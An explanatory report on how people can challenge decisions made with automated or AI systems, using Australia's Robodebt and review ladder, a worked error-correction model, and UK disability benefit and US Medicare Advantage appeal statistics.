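# Internal and External Review of Decisions Made with AI

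## How a decision made with AI can be challenged

Welfare agencies, insurers and online platforms use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then approves. An agency or company that does so is the deploying organisation. A person who thinks a decision is wrong can ask the deploying organisation to reconsider it (internal review) or can go to an outside body, such as a tribunal, court, ombudsman or dispute body (external review). The law often requires the person to seek internal review first.

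Countries rely mainly on different safeguards. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney (2026) lists three: public hearings before a rule takes effect, as in the United States; tribunals that remake a challenged decision; and the courts. Carney adds that each has failed somewhere when dealing with automated welfare decisions. Australia relies most on tribunals. The worked example below uses its social security system because the stages of review are clear, from the first letter to the highest court.

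### What counts as a decision made with AI

The phrase "a decision made with AI" covers systems that have little in common technically. The simplest apply fixed arithmetic and involve no training. For example, a program may take a fortnight's earnings, subtract an allowance and cut the payment at a set rate, and a reviewer can redo the sum with a calculator. Other systems use trained models. A risk score is a model's estimate, usually based on past cases, of how likely a claim is to be wrong or a borrower to default. A person or another program then acts on the score. Social media platforms use content classifiers, models that sort posts and pictures into permitted and prohibited. With a trained model there may be no written rule to check the output against, so a reviewer needs to do more than redo the sum.

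Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, is one of the simpler cases. It used data matching (comparing tax records with welfare records) and income averaging, not machine learning. Anton van den Hengel (2023), director of Adelaide's Centre for Augmented Reasoning, said after the royal commission reported that the scheme had used no AI. Carney considers it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making, since the government had mostly just removed human investigators from an existing matching process. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model in its childcare benefits affair to select claims for staff to check. A definition limited to machine learning would exclude Robodebt, which would be odd because the people affected can challenge a decision in the same ways whether or not it involved machine learning.

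### One debt, two errors

Suppose that Nadia works irregular shifts in a bakery and receives an unemployment payment from Centrelink, the welfare arm of the government agency Services Australia. A program compares the earnings she reported with her employer's payroll records and calculates that Centrelink has overpaid her by $1,840. This example follows the real procedure.

Her debt contains two mistakes. The first adds $700 because the file includes a payslip belonging to another worker with the same name. This is a case error, a mistake confined to one decision, such as a wrong fact or a missing document. The remaining $1,140 arises because the program spreads wages across fortnights in a way the statute does not allow, both for her and for everybody with similar payslips. This is a rule error, a mistake in the rule, model or reading of the law that an organisation applies to many people.

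The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, a submission to a parliamentary committee, describes an investigation, which ended in July 2023, into a rule error of this kind. Since at least 2003, Services Australia had been calculating payments by income apportionment, a method that social security law did not permit. The count of affected debts was about 108,000, and the Ombudsman suspected that the true number was higher.

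### Up the ladder

Nadia first learns of the debt from Centrelink. The staff manual, Services Australia's *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*, tells decision makers to contact a person before they finalise an unfavourable decision and to let her supply new information. The Department of Social Services' *Steps in the social security review & appeals system* explains that, under social security law, a decision by a computer program counts as a decision by the Secretary, the official who heads the department. Nadia can therefore seek review of the program's decision as if an official had made it.

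Outside social security, a person may find that there is no "decision" to challenge. The Commonwealth Ombudsman contrasts two cases. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court held that a software-generated letter, which purported to waive interest on a tax debt, was not a decision because no person had considered whether to waive it. The tax office could therefore still charge the interest. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated an automated credit score as the decision when a lender had relied on it to refuse a loan, even though a person at the lender had nominally made the decision.

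Carney would base the right to challenge an AI tool's output on how that output affects people. A tool that assigns jobseekers to more or less intensive support affects whether they can meet the conditions of their payment, so they should be able to challenge its output. A tool that only selects files for a fraud check should not, in Carney's view, be open to individual challenge, because it does no more than a human investigator choosing which case to open first. Regulators should still check such a tool for bias. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the fraud check itself does not harm the person being checked.

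Internal review starts informally. If Nadia rings and shows that the payslip is not hers, the officer who answers can correct the error without an application. She can also ask an experienced officer for an explanation, or apply for a formal review by an authorised review officer, a senior official who had no part in the original decision. That officer can consider new evidence and change the outcome, and must send her written reasons, including the findings of fact and the evidence behind them. Nadia can still challenge the new decision, which replaces the old one in her case but does not by itself change decisions about other people.

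The review officer could strike out the $700 but leave the $1,140, because the agency's own guidance prescribes the spreading method. This outcome is plausible because the officer works for the agency whose reading of the statute is in doubt. The department gives itself 49 days for a formal review, and Carney notes that the wait can be much longer.

Nadia can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal only at this point, and doing so is free for her. The tribunal replaced an older one in October 2024. The Law Handbook SA, a legal guide for the public, describes it as completely independent of Centrelink, with decisions that bind both sides. The tribunal carries out merits review, meaning it decides the case afresh instead of checking only whether the agency acted lawfully. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines the aim as the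 "correct and preferable" decision, meaning one that is correct in law and, where the law allows several options, the best of them on the facts.

Under the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, the tribunal has every power that the original decision-maker had. It can affirm the decision, vary it, set it aside and substitute its own, or send the matter back with orders or recommendations. It can re-examine Nadia's payslips and interpret the statute for itself. It normally follows lawful government policy unless the case gives strong reasons not to. In Nadia's case, the tribunal finds that the spreading method is unlawful and cancels the remaining $1,140.

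The order settles only Nadia's debt. Since 2024, though, the tribunal has had two ways to give a ruling effect beyond a single case. Its President can refer a case that raises an issue of significance to a special panel. Other members, except judges who sit on the tribunal, must then have regard to the panel's decision in similar cases, although a member's decision is still valid if they fail to do so. The President can also notify ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the review system, of a problem that affects many cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Systemic issues notices* lists two such notices, one of them about the automatic use of tax refunds to pay off alleged family assistance debts. An agency has three months to report to the Council on what it has done, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees a real correction.

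Either side can ask for a second tribunal review and, after that, appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law. The court reviews whether the decision was lawful. It will consider whether the statute permits the spreading method, but it will not rehear an argument about whose payslip was in the file, because that is a question of fact. If the law allows several outcomes, the court does not choose among them. Its decision can be appealed to the High Court, with the High Court's permission.

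Each step of review considers a narrower question, but the answer may affect more people. A court's reading of a statute matters to everyone under the same provision, and a point of law in the Federal Court ended Robodebt. Agencies do not always follow rulings on the law. The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) followed a dispute over income apportionment, in which an agency appealed against a tribunal ruling and paused the affected cases, but kept applying its own interpretation to people who wanted a decision. In the Council's view, an agency that disagrees with a court or tribunal on the law may appeal, seek a stay or pause other cases, but if it does none of these, it must apply the law as the court or tribunal has read it, including to future cases.

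### The ombudsman beside the ladder

Nadia could also complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which is outside this sequence. According to the office's *Our role*, its staff examine how the agency reached its decision and recommend improvements, but they do not make a new decision. They often suggest that the complainant complain to the agency first. The Ombudsman cannot cancel Nadia's debt, and the agency can reject the recommendations.

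The Ombudsman can look beyond Nadia's case by opening an own-motion investigation, an inquiry that the office starts on its own initiative. These investigations usually examine a system rather than a single complaint, so they can cover people who never objected. The report must give reasons and may recommend remedies, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Own motion investigation factsheet for agencies* (2021). An agency that faces criticism has the right to respond first, and the Ombudsman decides whether to publish the report.

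The income apportionment inquiry shows both the reach and the weakness of this power. It exposed a method that had been in use for about twenty years. A follow-up in December 2023 found that the Department of Social Services was correcting past decisions only for people who asked for a review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair and unreasonable because many of those affected might not know anything was wrong, but the remedy was still only a recommendation.

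### Three jobs that review can do

Cancelling Nadia's debt corrects her case. Correcting the rule requires changing the program so that it stops producing the same false debt for others. The organisation also needs to be more careful, so that it tests the next program against the statute before it sends the letters.

Official statements of purpose tend to combine the last two jobs. The Administrative Review Council said the main objective of merits review was to reach the right result in the individual case. It also listed better and more consistent first decisions as a longer-term aim, along with openness and accountability. The jobs need to be separated because an organisation can do one without the others. It can refund Nadia but keep using the method, fix the method for next year but leave old debts in place, or correct both the method and the debts without learning how the error arose.

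Services Australia attempts the third job in its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, last updated in February 2026. The agency promises a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes, to see what each one means for its policies and the legislation it administers. This is sensible, but an error won't trigger a legal review unless somebody contests it all the way to the tribunal.

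### Who should look first, and who should have the last word

People who favour investing in internal review cite its speed, low cost and access to data. An officer on the phone has the record open and can fix a problem with a payslip in minutes. The organisation also holds the decisions that nobody challenged, so it can audit a random sample and check the rest for any fault it finds. Carney, who is sceptical of agency self-correction, accepts that internal processes can detect the greatest volume and range of problems. Correcting many decisions at once also depends on the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan for this before they adopt AI, with options such as waiving a whole class of debts.

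The objection to internal review is that the organisation has a stake in the outcome. It may need the savings, or find its own reading of the law easier to administer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has seen staff come to treat convenient misreadings of the law as beyond question, and at least once staff explained a departure from the statute by saying that the law was wrong. An internal reviewer trained in the same office may well share the misreading. Carney calls it "heroic optimism" to expect bureaucracies to correct themselves. Compulsory internal steps also wear people out before they reach an independent reviewer.

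An external reviewer did not design the rule and does not have to find the money if it is overturned, which is an advantage especially when the error is in the rule itself. But external review has limited capacity. By Carney's figures, the new tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and the end of June 2025, while Robodebt at its height generated about 20,000 debts a week. No plausible increase in hearings would let a tribunal review that many debts one case at a time.

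The other difficulty is getting and understanding information about the system. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026) found that a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a shortage of expertise all hampered British review bodies. Sometimes even the agency does not hold the relevant material. In a New South Wales case that the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites, a person asked for the algorithm and source code behind a rent subsidy calculation. The state's tribunal upheld the department's refusal because a contractor had designed the program and the department had no access to the documents. The federal tribunal has more power to obtain information than that applicant had. Under the 2024 Act, agencies must give it their reasons and documents, and it can summon other people to produce theirs, but someone at the hearing still has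 to be able to understand the material.

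## How much error a chain of reviews can remove

A chain of reviews corrects an error only if several things happen in turn. The person has to challenge the decision. If the internal reviewer misses the error, the person has to go on to an external body, and that body has to catch it. Multiplying the chances gives the number of errors of one type that the chain corrects:

*E* × *a* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *b* × *x*]

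Here *E* is the number of wrong decisions of that type, and *a* is the take-up rate, the share of people affected by a decision who challenge it. Internal review catches the error with probability *d*. A share *b* of the people whose error it misses go on to external review, which catches the error with probability *x*. Case errors and rule errors need separate calculations because *d* can differ so much between them.

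In this invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 4,000 contain a case error and a different 6,000 contain a rule error. One in ten people with a wrong decision challenges it. Internal review catches 60% of the case errors it sees but only 5% of the rule errors, because its staff apply the agency's own reading of the law. A fifth of the people whose errors it misses go on to external review, which catches 80% of the errors that reach it.

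| | Case errors | Rule errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| People challenge | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Internal review corrects | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| People go on | 32 | 114 | 146 |
| External review corrects | 25.6 | 91.2 | 116.8 |
| Total corrected | 265.6 | 121.2 | 386.8 |

The chain corrects about 387 of the 10,000 errors, or 3.9%. Because 9,000 errors never reach a reviewer, even perfect reviewers would correct only 1,000. An external body that never missed an error would raise the total to 416, while doubling the take-up rate would raise it to 774. If everyone whose error internal review missed went on to the external body, the total would be 854.

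The formula can overstate how much error reviews remove, because it assumes that every error caught is corrected. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on what stops people from contesting algorithmic decisions, lists barriers at several points in the chain. A refusal without reasons gives the person little to argue against, which lowers *a*. Some people have no way to appeal. Others win their appeal but the error remains, as when a bureau admits a mistake but does not update the record.

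### One ruling applied to everyone

So far each successful challenge has helped one person. Suppose instead that the agency applies an external ruling against its rule to all 6,000 people with the rule error. The chain still corrects 266 case errors, but it now corrects all the rule errors too, for a total of about 6,266, or 63%. The gain is roughly sixteenfold, with no better reviewers and no more complaints, because the agency applies the ruling to everyone with the rule error.

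An agency might not do this. In the income apportionment affair, the department was correcting past decisions only for people who asked. The 114 rule-error cases also all depend on the same legal question. If every tribunal member reads the statute the same way, there is an 80% chance that all the appeals succeed and a 20% chance that they all fail and the rule survives. If each case instead had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one win would be almost certain.

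### When the second reviewer makes the same mistakes

The same problem can arise between one stage of review and the next. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80 of 100 wrong decisions if working alone. The first catches 80 and leaves 20. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the second catches 16 of those 20, and 4 errors remain. If the second reviewer misses exactly the cases that the first missed, all 20 remain, even though the second reviewer is just as capable.

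For this reason, *x* in the formula has to be the external body's success rate on errors that internal review has already missed. Its success rate on errors in general could be much higher.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without consulting each other if they find the same errors hard to catch, as two officers trained in the same office might, or two AI models. If one officer checked all 10,000 errors in the example, whether or not anyone complained, they would catch 2,700, or 27%. A second officer with the same strengths would catch only 1,245 of the remaining 7,300, or 17%, because 5,700 of those are rule errors. A lawyer who caught just 5% of case errors but 60% of rule errors would find 3,500 of the same 7,300. When choosing a second reviewer, their average accuracy matters less than whether they catch what the first reviewer tends to miss.

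### What an overturn rate leaves out

The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes. It does not measure the share of all decisions that are wrong, because it also depends on how many people challenge correct decisions. Suppose another 1,800 people complain about correct decisions, 180 of them go on to external review, and no reviewer wrongly finds in their favour. Internal review now changes 270 of 2,800 decisions, about 10%, and external review changes 117 of 326, about 36%.

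In this example 10% of all decisions were wrong, and the internal figure looks accurate only by coincidence. It would be 27% if there were no complaints about correct decisions, and about 6% if there were twice as many, even with the same number of errors and equally skilled reviewers.

The overturn rate is also a poor measure of the external reviewer's performance. Suppose internal review improves and catches half of the rule errors put to it instead of 5%. The external body's overturn rate then falls from 36% to 27% because fewer errors reach it, although its own work has not changed. A hostile reader could interpret the drop as a sign that the external body had become more lenient.

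American health insurance provides real figures to check this against. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, and they often require the insurer's approval before treatment. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had medical coding experts and physicians examine a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed in 2014–2016. The years differ, and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, but I would not expect either difference to explain so large a gap.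 More likely, people with strong cases appeal more often.

In the sample, the insurers reversed every wrong refusal of treatment that somebody appealed. But wrong refusals made up 13% of all refusals, and those that the insurers reversed within three months made up only 3%, so roughly three-quarters of the errors still stood. The audit also found a fault that no appeal had revealed. One insurer's system had matched a physiotherapy claim to the wrong taxpayer number and refused payment. The insurer noticed only when the auditors asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

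An overturn rate is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong unless the reviewed cases were chosen at random. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, and that insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals. The office reasonably said this raised concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. But even if every overturned refusal was an error, the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 17% (if all the unappealed refusals were right) to 99% (if all were wrong). An overturned refusal may also have been correct on the original file. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) points out that the first request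 may have lacked the required documents.

Random checks have their own weakness, because their results depend on how someone defines an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals has its staff check a random sample of its draft decisions, and it estimated that 87.5% of those under its newer procedure were accurate in fiscal year 2021. Yet GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the court above the board had sent back about 80% of the decisions appealed to it over three years. Part of the difference is probably due to the court seeing only decisions that someone chose to appeal. Some of the rest is due to different definitions of error, since the board's staff count only errors they consider "undebatable", while the court often sends a case back because the board explained its findings poorly. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents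 performance, veterans suffer*, argue that the board's checks gave it no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful measure of performance.

Legal scholars have studied this selection problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Parties tend to settle when they agree on who would win, which leaves the close cases for the court. Priest and Klein predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of trials whatever the legal standard, so win rates would reveal nothing about the law or the quality of the cases. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) conclude that the evidence strongly supports the selection effect, only modestly supports the 50% prediction, and suggests that win rates do carry some information. Overturn rates do too, provided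 there is also evidence about who complains and about the decisions that nobody challenges.

### Do wronged people select themselves?

Selection makes overturn rates hard to interpret, but it is also the main economic argument for appeals. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, starts from the fact that people who lose a case have information about whether the decision was wrong. If they appeal mainly when it was wrong, the higher body finds errors cheaply because it rehears only some cases. That can be a better use of money than making every first decision more carefully.

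Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) gives the condition under which only people who received wrong decisions appeal. The cost of appealing must be lower than the expected return to someone who received a wrong decision and higher than the expected return to someone who received a right one. Suppose that $1,000 is at stake and that an appeal succeeds 80% of the time against a wrong decision and 10% of the time against a right one. The expected returns are then $800 and $100. If appealing costs $300 in time and worry, only wronged people appeal. If it costs $50, everyone appeals, but adding a $100 fee deters the people who received right decisions. If it costs $900, nobody appeals, but a $600 subsidy makes appealing worthwhile for wronged people only.

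Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that if only wronged people appealed, a rational judge would realize this and could reverse every decision without reading the file. People with correct decisions would then appeal too, and appeals would no longer separate them from the wronged. Shavell answers that judges should decide on what happened at trial and draw no inference from the appeal itself. Courts are supposed to behave this way, so the objection seems less damaging in practice than in the model.

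A more serious difficulty for automated decisions is that many people do not know they have been wronged. Nadia can see that a payslip is not hers, but she can't see that a program has spread her wages in a way the statute forbids. Suppose someone in her position thinks there is a 15% chance that the decision is wrong. Her expected return is $205, less than the $300 cost, so she does not appeal even if the decision is wrong. A $100 subsidy would persuade her to appeal, but it would also persuade everyone else with the same letter and the same doubts, including those whose decisions were right. Fees and subsidies can separate wronged people from the rest only if the two groups have different beliefs about their chances. Shavell's original article discusses litigants with imperfect information, but imperfect information is the normal case when a rule error is hidden.

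In the worked example, 10% of people with wrong decisions complain, compared with 2% of people with correct decisions (1,800 of 90,000). If people with a rule error cannot tell that anything is wrong, their rate might also be 2%. The chain would then correct about 24 rule errors instead of 121, and 23 rule-error cases would reach the external body instead of 114.

Money also affects who appeals. In *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of appeals against algorithmic property valuations, 13% of owners appealed and about half of them won a reduction. An owner whose home was assessed about 2.7 times higher was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win. Shavell's condition suggests that owners with more at stake would appeal more often, whether or not their valuations were worse. In this case, the appeals undid little of the algorithm's improvement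 in fairness.

Appeals may also prevent errors, which the formula does not count. In Shavell (2006), *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, a decision-maker who can predict appeals stays close enough to the right decision that appealing is not worth the cost. The threat of appeal works even if nobody appeals, whereas random monitoring costs money even when the decisions are good. Shavell notes that the threat is weaker where only one side can appeal, as often happens with benefits, because nobody challenges an error in the claimant's favour. Errors too small to justify the cost of an appeal also go unchallenged. If a program took $200 too much from each of 6,000 people, and an appeal cost each of them $300, the agency would collect $1.2 million without facing an appeal. The right of appeal can even make first decisions worse. In a formal model by Hübert (2019), it lets unbiased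 judges put less effort into getting cases right.

### Wrongful reversals and the cost of review

The worked example assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Suppose internal review wrongly reverses 10% of the 1,800 correct decisions that people challenge. It would then correct 270 errors but create 180, for a net gain of 90 correct decisions. Its overturn rate would rise from 10% to 16%, so a worse reviewer would look more generous and perhaps more independent. Applying a ruling to everyone also makes a mistake more harmful, because a wrong ruling on a sound rule would make thousands of correct decisions wrong at once.

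Review also costs money, and about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). In Shavell's example, an appeal costs everyone involved $100,000 in total and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society, so an appeal is worth hearing only if its chance of success is above 40%. For weaker cases, a $20,000 preliminary review can be worthwhile. If it shows whether the true chance is 10% or 90%, it pays for itself when the initial estimate is 25%, but not when it is 15%. Shavell would let people choose between this cheaper route and a full appeal.

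The value of a reversal depends on how many people it applies to. Suppose that in the worked example an internal review costs $200 and an external one $3,000. The whole chain then costs about $1.5 million, or roughly $4,000 for each error corrected. If the agency applies the ruling to everyone, the cost per corrected error drops to about $250, not counting the cost of redoing the 6,000 decisions.

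The person deciding whether to appeal has little reason to take this into account. Shavell observes that appellants have an incentive to appeal too often because they do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, but also an incentive to appeal too rarely because they may gain nothing from a new precedent. The second effect can be very large for a rule error. Nadia's appeal against the spreading method is worth $1,140 to her. If 6,000 people had debts of that size, a ruling applied to all of them would be worth about $6.8 million.

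## Review by the organisation that made the decision

Most people who challenge a decision get only an internal review. In England and Wales, about two-thirds of requests to reconsider a disability benefit decision are not followed by an appeal, because the person won, accepted the answer or gave up.

Published figures for two systems are detailed enough to follow people from the first refusal to an outside reviewer. The first is Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Its officials decide claims, usually after a health professional has assessed the person. The second is Medicare Advantage in the United States, where insurers increasingly use AI to process requests for treatment, although their published totals do not separate refusals made with AI from the rest.

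### From complaint to new decision

A British benefits claimant has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to a tribunal. In Medicare Advantage, the patient, a representative or the prescribing doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider. The insurer has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient, according to *Provider networks and prior authorization in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

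The organisation then assigns a reviewer. Thomas and Tomlinson (2017), in *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*, found that British departments normally choose someone other than the original decision-maker, though the law seldom requires it. For homelessness decisions, the law requires a reviewer who had no part in the decision and is senior to the official who made it.

The reviewer works mainly from the file, without a hearing. The file contains what the first official saw and anything the claimant has added. The reviewer follows the same departmental guidance as the first official and, in a mandatory reconsideration, also relies on the original health assessment. Critics cited by Thomas and Tomlinson complain that reviewers habitually trust reports by the department's contractors over other medical evidence, whereas tribunals treat such a report as one piece of evidence among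 several.

How much a reviewer may change depends partly on whether they decide the claim afresh or let the decision stand unless something has plainly gone wrong. Scotland has replaced Personal Independence Payment with its own benefit, and officials there make a new determination when someone objects. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) set out to explain why the Scottish process changes more decisions than the British one. Fewer people ask for a review in Scotland, so reviewers there may also be seeing stronger cases. The Commission points out that a British reconsideration can lower an award as well as raise it, which gives people with a partial award a reason not to ask for one.

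When the review is over, the organisation mostly records how long it took and whether the decision changed. Medicare Advantage insurers have reported totals for each contract with the government, without breaking them down by type of treatment. Nobody can tell from totals alone whether 500 people complained about 500 different facts or about the same bad rule. According to KFF, the federal agency that runs Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail.

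### What a second look catches

Internal review works well when the first decision went wrong because a document was missing. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was automatically refusing disability claims from people who missed the deadline for returning a form. Many asked for reconsideration, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose sharply that July. DWP's statistical release *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to those refusals.

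Longer-run figures show the same pattern. Over the five years to April 2026, 28% of reconsiderations changed the award, but only about 20% did where the original decision had followed a health assessment. Refusals made before any assessment, often because of a missing form, must therefore be changed much more often. A reviewer can accept a late form without disagreeing with a colleague's judgement about how far someone can walk.

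It also helps if reviewers seek more evidence. In 2019 the DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration to ask for more information. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. There was no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed, but the rise was large and followed a specific change in what reviewers did. By mid-2022 the rate had fallen back to about its mid-2018 level, and the published figures do not show how much contact reviewers were still making.

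According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, the printouts from Centrelink's debt systems are so full of acronyms that hurried reviewers often miss keying errors and check basic facts instead, such as whether the person has a partner. Staff may therefore struggle to find a mistake even when their organisation holds the data needed to find it.

Internal review's other strengths are speed and volume. The DWP completed 91,000 disability benefit reconsiderations in the three months to April 2026. Thomas and Tomlinson estimated that a reconsideration cost about £80 and a tribunal appeal £592. In 2016 the typical reconsideration of another benefit, for people whose health limits their work, took about nine days, while social security appeals took an average of 17 weeks. Thomas and Tomlinson doubted that reviewers could do the job properly at that pace, and departments conceded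 that they might not have found the right balance. Reconsiderations are no longer so quick, with a median of 43 days for new disability claims in April 2026, after a fall of 36 days in a single quarter.

### Where the second look stops

A reviewer who applies the organisation's rule correctly will uphold the decisions that the rule gets wrong. For example, the federal audit of American health insurers described earlier found two common causes of incorrect refusals. Some insurers said that a file lacked documents when it already had enough. Others applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

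A second reviewer can easily correct the mistake about documents, but one who accepts the X-ray requirement without questioning it will find that the refusal was correct. Insurers reversed the wrong refusals of treatment in the audit's sample on appeal, but approving one patient's scan does not remove the requirement for the next patient. A federal regulation, in force since 2024, was needed to stop insurers from adding their own criteria where Medicare already has rules.

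Reviewers may also have nowhere to report a bad rule. The DWP used to answer its decision-makers' questions about guidance one at a time. Thomas and Tomlinson say it later began sending the questions back through managers, who could see whether one official or a whole team needed training. This is a sensible way to deal with staff who misunderstand the guidance, but it does little for an official who understands it and thinks it contradicts the statute.

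Britain's Home Office replaced many rights of appeal in immigration cases with internal review after 2014. An independent inspector reported in 2016 that junior, untrained staff were doing the reviews, that checks on their work were ineffective and that some of the original decision-makers received no systematic feedback. Reviewers had missed errors and turned away valid applications. They found for the applicant in 18% of cases, while tribunals allowed more than 45% of immigration appeals.

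Targets can discourage reviewers from changing decisions. In 2017 the DWP disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it wanted reconsiderations to uphold 80% of original decisions. In 2016–17 they upheld 87.5%. The department defended the target as an indicator of how good the first decisions were, and later dropped it. It is reasonable to track the share of decisions upheld, since sound decisions should be upheld on review, but making it a target is perverse because reviewers can meet it by rejecting valid complaints.

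It is hard to say how much damage the target did. The share of successful reconsiderations fell from 35% in 2013 to 17% in 2017, while the share of successful social security appeals rose from 40% to 65%. Pressure to uphold decisions would produce that pattern, but so would hurried reviews or a change in the kinds of cases people brought.

### Who gives up before the tribunal

The DWP's latest figures cover decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025 after a health assessment, and count challenges up to March 2026. An award review is a check on whether someone who already receives the benefit should keep it.

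| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share that people asked the DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Tribunal hearings that favoured the claimant | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

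For every 1,000 initial decisions, about 200 people ask for reconsideration and 32 of them get a different award. About 70 appeal. The DWP concedes 13 of those appeals before a hearing, and the tribunal overturns roughly 30 decisions. So the DWP changes more decisions than the tribunal does, though it makes more than a quarter of its changes only after someone has appealed. Some appeals were still open when the DWP counted, so the appeal figures will rise a little.

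That leaves roughly 100 people per 1,000 who asked for reconsideration, got no change and stopped. If they had appealed and won as often as the people who went to a hearing, the tribunal would have overturned another 65 decisions, about twice the number it overturns now. They might well have won less often, because some of them probably stopped after reading a convincing explanation. But Thomas and Tomlinson cite research in which people's reasons for challenging a decision often had little to do with its quality, and they worry that compulsory review tires people out.

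Older figures also show this drop-off. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, counted 780,000 disability benefit awards that reconsideration left unchanged between April 2013 and September 2020. Only 46% of those claimants appealed, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. In the newer figures for initial decisions, the share who appealed is at most about 40%, assuming that every appeal came from somebody whose award had not changed.

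The 16% and 65% figures describe different people, since the tribunal sees mainly those who were sure enough, or had enough help, to continue. The tribunal also sees different evidence because its members can question the claimant in person, and social security appellants who choose an oral hearing win more often than those who rely on papers. A tribunal can therefore correctly overturn a decision even when the reviewer made no mistake on the file, so the difference between the two figures is not the reviewers' failure rate.

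### When the file goes on by itself

In Medicare Advantage, patients do not have to request external review. *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, guidance from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that an insurer must automatically send the file to an outside contractor if it upholds any part of its refusal. In the formula from the previous section, *b*, the share of people who go on to external review, is therefore close to 1.

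Most health insurance refusals are never reviewed because nobody appeals them. According to KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 470,000, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers changed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. Appeals can be even rarer. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* cites an analysis of plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In 2023, these plans refused 20% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and people appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals.

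KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, while the earlier figure of 80.7% covers all insurers and includes urgent requests, so the drop is not evidence that reviewers became stricter.

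Insurers reverse far more of their own Medicare Advantage refusals than the outside contractor does. In 2022, they reconsidered about 330,000 refusals and approved treatment in 82% of cases, or roughly 270,000 (MedPAC, 2025). Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* reports that the contractor received 165,000 appeals that year and overturned 3.0% of them (about 5,000), down from 7.1% in 2016.

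These totals are not directly comparable because the contractor's 165,000 cases include disputes over payment for care already given. The narrower counts are also inconsistent. Insurers reported that in 2021 they upheld, in whole or in part, about 43,000 refusals of treatment, but the contractor decided about 52,000 cases that were urgent or concerned future treatment. MedPAC could not match cases between the two sets of records.

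Selection probably explains much of the low rate. The insurer approves the strongest cases before the contractor sees any, and the weak ones are sent on whether or not the patient thinks they have merit. In New York, outside reviewers see only the cases that patients or their doctors choose to pursue. They overturned 46.7% of 51,394 refusals between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Because the two groups review different kinds of cases, the fifteenfold difference in their rates does not mean that New York's reviewers are fifteen times as good at finding errors.

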